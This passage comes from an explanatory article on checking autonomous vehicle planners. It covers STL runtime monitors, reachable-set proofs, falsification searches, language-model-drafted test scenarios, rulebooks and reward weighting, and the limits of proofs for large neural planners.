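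It also treats vehicles as points that must stay at least a metre apart. The cars in the simulation are 4.22 metres long, so a plan can satisfy this rule and still end in a collision. (The planner doesn't even guarantee the metre, because it adds the distances along two axes. Half a metre along each counts as one metre, but the points are only 0.71 metres apart.)

A second component therefore simulates each plan with a detailed model of the car and the full outlines of the vehicles, and an STL monitor checks the result. If the plan fails, the component tries similar steering and acceleration commands. If none of them passes, the car brakes as hard as it can. In a test in a simulated town with 160 other vehicles, the car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane. It hit the vehicle without the monitor but stopped in time with it.

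This is good evidence that monitoring can make up for a crude model, but monitoring doesn't make the system provably safe. No part of the system checks that full braking would avoid a crash. At 8 m/s², braking to a stop from any speed above 29 km/h takes longer than the one second that the monitor looks ahead, so a plan can pass when a collision is already unavoidable. The system also slowed to four updates a second when 18 vehicles were nearby, although Aasi and colleagues required ten.

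### Proof by reachable sets

Engineers can cover every case within a model by calculating a *reachable set*, which contains every state the car could get into. Suppose a car is between 59 and 61 metres from a stop line, travels at between 19 and 21 m/s, and brakes at between 4 and 5 m/s². It needs between 36.1 and 55.1 metres to stop, so even in the worst case it stops about 3.9 metres before the line. This proves the STL property "never cross the stop line" for all those positions, speeds and braking rates, without testing them one by one.

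For complicated systems, a program can't calculate the exact set, so it calculates a larger one that certainly contains it. If this added five metres in the example, the set would extend past the line and the proof would fail, even though the car always stops in time. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the car is unsafe.

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) used this method on a simulated quadcopter whose motion is described by 12 quantities. They proved that it would follow a planned path safely from every starting state in a given range and under every disturbance up to a given size. The quadcopter had to stay inside a safe region and finish at the goal, and both requirements are simple to write in STL. Compliance with a traffic rule that depends on other drivers is harder to prove, because the reachable set must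 include everything those drivers might do.

### Searching for failures

When engineers cannot find a proof, they can search for a counterexample. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran seven scenarios based on common types of crash, such as those at junctions, for 30 minutes each. The car's centre always had to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle. Running five simulations in parallel produced between 2.7 and 5 times as many tests as running one at a time.

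More tests can also narrow the estimate of how often the car fails. When the program spread its tests evenly instead of concentrating on likely failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate became about half as wide. But that rate applies to the ranges of speeds and positions an engineer wrote into the scenario, not to real traffic.

The rule is a poor definition of danger. Lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so two cars passing each other normally in neighbouring lanes violate it. Viswanadha and colleagues say that violations correspond only approximately to collisions and near-collisions, so someone has to check each counterexample before treating it as a fault.

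### Language models as authors of test scenarios

Engineers also have to specify the tests. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, asked language models to write them as STL formulas from descriptions in ordinary language. For a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly, part of the researchers' own formula is

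F[0.8,2] G[0,1](acceleration < −3.5 m/s²).

The formula requires the vehicle to start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² at some moment between 0.8 and 2 seconds, and to keep braking that hard for a second. A program then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula. Other parts of the specification require that the car under test can avoid a crash, even though it may not react until 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable.

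Six language models wrote 698 first drafts. An automatic checker rejected 111 of them for reasons such as an unknown term or a car that reacts before the danger is visible. The rejected drafts produced three valid scenarios without correction and 15 after the models corrected them.

Even so, only 152 of the 698 attempts gave a valid scenario. In most attempts that failed after passing the checker, the program couldn't satisfy a rule about staying on the road. Typically, the draft required a vehicle crossing from the side to stay on the road that the car under test was using. The checker accepts such a formula because its grammar is correct, but the formula doesn't describe the intended scene. Two drafts of the same description for the same scene also often gave different results. In 52 of the 75 pairs with at least one valid scenario, only one draft gave a valid scenario.

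When the researchers wrote the formulas themselves, separate checks confirmed 203 of the 204 scenarios that the STL monitor accepted. The monitor also rejected 81 scenarios that passed those checks. A well-written formula can therefore be a reliable filter, but someone still has to establish that a newly drafted formula is well written.

### Certifying the least bad option

A rulebook is harder to verify than a fixed prohibition. One recording is enough to refute the claim that a car never crosses a solid line. A car follows a rulebook if, in every situation, no available trajectory ranks above the one it chose. To check this, an investigator needs to know every trajectory the car could have taken.

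In the case of the fallen load, the car's records are enough to rule out braking alone. To establish that crossing the line was the least bad option, an investigator must also work out whether moving half as far would have been enough, and how an oncoming driver would have reacted to each manoeuvre, which nobody can observe. The answer also depends on tyre grip, which determines which trajectories were available. The planner's search doesn't prove that crossing was the least bad option either, because it may have missed the best trajectory. The theorem that refinement preserves strict preferences concerns the ranking, and it holds whether or not the planner follows that ranking.

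Engineers can certify something weaker. They can require the planner to include a few standard manoeuvres among its candidates, such as full braking in the lane, and prove that it never chooses a trajectory it ranks below any of them. The proof covers a short piece of comparison code. The guarantee still depends on the predictions behind the violation scores, and the car may miss a better option that isn't among the candidates.

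Falsification can use the ranking of rules to find the most important failures. Viswanadha and colleagues tested a car approaching a junction with five other cars, with a separate rule for keeping 5 metres from each. Their program stores the worst failures so far, as ranked by the rulebook. It then divides its tests between the speeds and positions that led to those failures and ones it has rarely tried. The table shows how many of the five rules the program made the car break.

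| Rulebook | One simulation at a time | Five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules ranked in order | 4 | 5 |
| Some pairs ranked | 4 | 5 |
| No ranking | 3 | 4 |

When the researchers merged the five rules into a single objective, a test counted as a failure only if the car broke all of them, and the search found no failures. A test that broke four rules earned no more credit than one that broke none, so the search had no signal that it was getting closer to a failure. But the merged version also used an older search method, which may explain part of the difference. Because the rules differ only in which car they refer to, the experiment shows that a ranking can guide a search, but not that the search finds the failures people care about most. Chang and colleagues' benchmark uses the same scenario language, Scenic, but its rules cover much more of driving.

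A counterexample to a single rule doesn't show that the car chose badly, because every alternative might have been worse. The avoidable scenarios from Zeng and colleagues help because each includes a trajectory that avoids the crash. They calculated that trajectory with knowledge of what the other vehicle would do, which a real car doesn't have, so they also tested simple braking. One planner they tested, which was reactive and used no learning, failed in eight scenarios. In seven, it was at fault for hitting the other vehicle, and braking would have avoided the collision. If a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, those seven cases show that the planner didn't choose the least bad option.

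### What a high reward proves

A weighted sum has no boundary between compliance and violation, so it isn't obvious what to verify. Engineers could try to prove that the total penalty never exceeds some limit. But with the weights from the fallen load example, hitting the load at 6 m/s adds 16 points, as much as a 160-second delay, so a limit of 16 points would allow the crash.

A limit on the total can be informative if the weights are far enough apart. In the packed total that Halder and colleagues use, a collision adds 32 and the other rules together add at most 27. A proof that the total always stays below 32 would therefore rule out collisions. Engineers could also try to prove that the car always gets the best possible total, but they would have to consider every alternative, as with a rulebook.

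Neither proof is necessary, because verification checks whether a policy, the car's way of choosing actions, satisfies a property. That check doesn't depend on how engineers produced the policy. They can train a car on a weighted sum and then check it against the RSS following distance or an STL formula about solid lines. The reward can influence how likely the car is to pass, but a high reward doesn't prove that it will. If a successful drive earns 50 points and a crash loses 50, a car that crashes once in 1,000 drives averages 49.9 points per drive and has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test drives without a crash.

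With a reward like the one from Bozkurt and colleagues, a car that earns the maximum is guaranteed to comply with the rules. Verifying compliance this way still requires proving that the car always earns the maximum, which is as hard as proving compliance directly.

### Large neural planners

The size of modern planners is the main obstacle to such proofs. According to Nath and colleagues, the tools that calculate reachable sets for neural networks can handle a few hundred neurons, while the planners in their paper often contain millions. As a network grows, the calculated sets become so much larger than the true ones that they are useless for proofs. Statistical methods can handle larger networks, but their guarantees are weaker and often assume that road conditions resemble those in the test data.

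Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying a small controller instead of the large planner. They train this controller, which has at most about 100 neurons, to follow paths that the planner has generated. Because each path is already fixed, the tool only has to analyse the controller and the vehicle's motion. If every reachable state is safe, they add the path to a library. During operation, the robot follows paths from the library, chosen to resemble what the planner would have done.

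The method worked with several kinds of generative planner, in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters and on a real two-wheeled robot, but the tests didn't include a car. The proofs also use a safe region that engineers define beforehand. On a road, that region changes whenever another driver brakes or turns, so a path certified for an empty lane would need a new proof once a car pulled into the lane.

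Testing is much more practical for large planners in cars. Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 of their modified scenarios from each of two datasets. Both planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than on the original scenes, and nearly all of the additional failures were collisions with the vehicle that created the danger.

The failure rate depends heavily on how dangerous the specification makes the scene. In one dataset's sudden-braking scenes, the researchers changed the formula so that the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill and left less room. This raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%. The results prove that both planners can crash when a crash is avoidable, but the rates don't measure how often either would crash on the road, because the researchers built the scenes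 to be dangerous.
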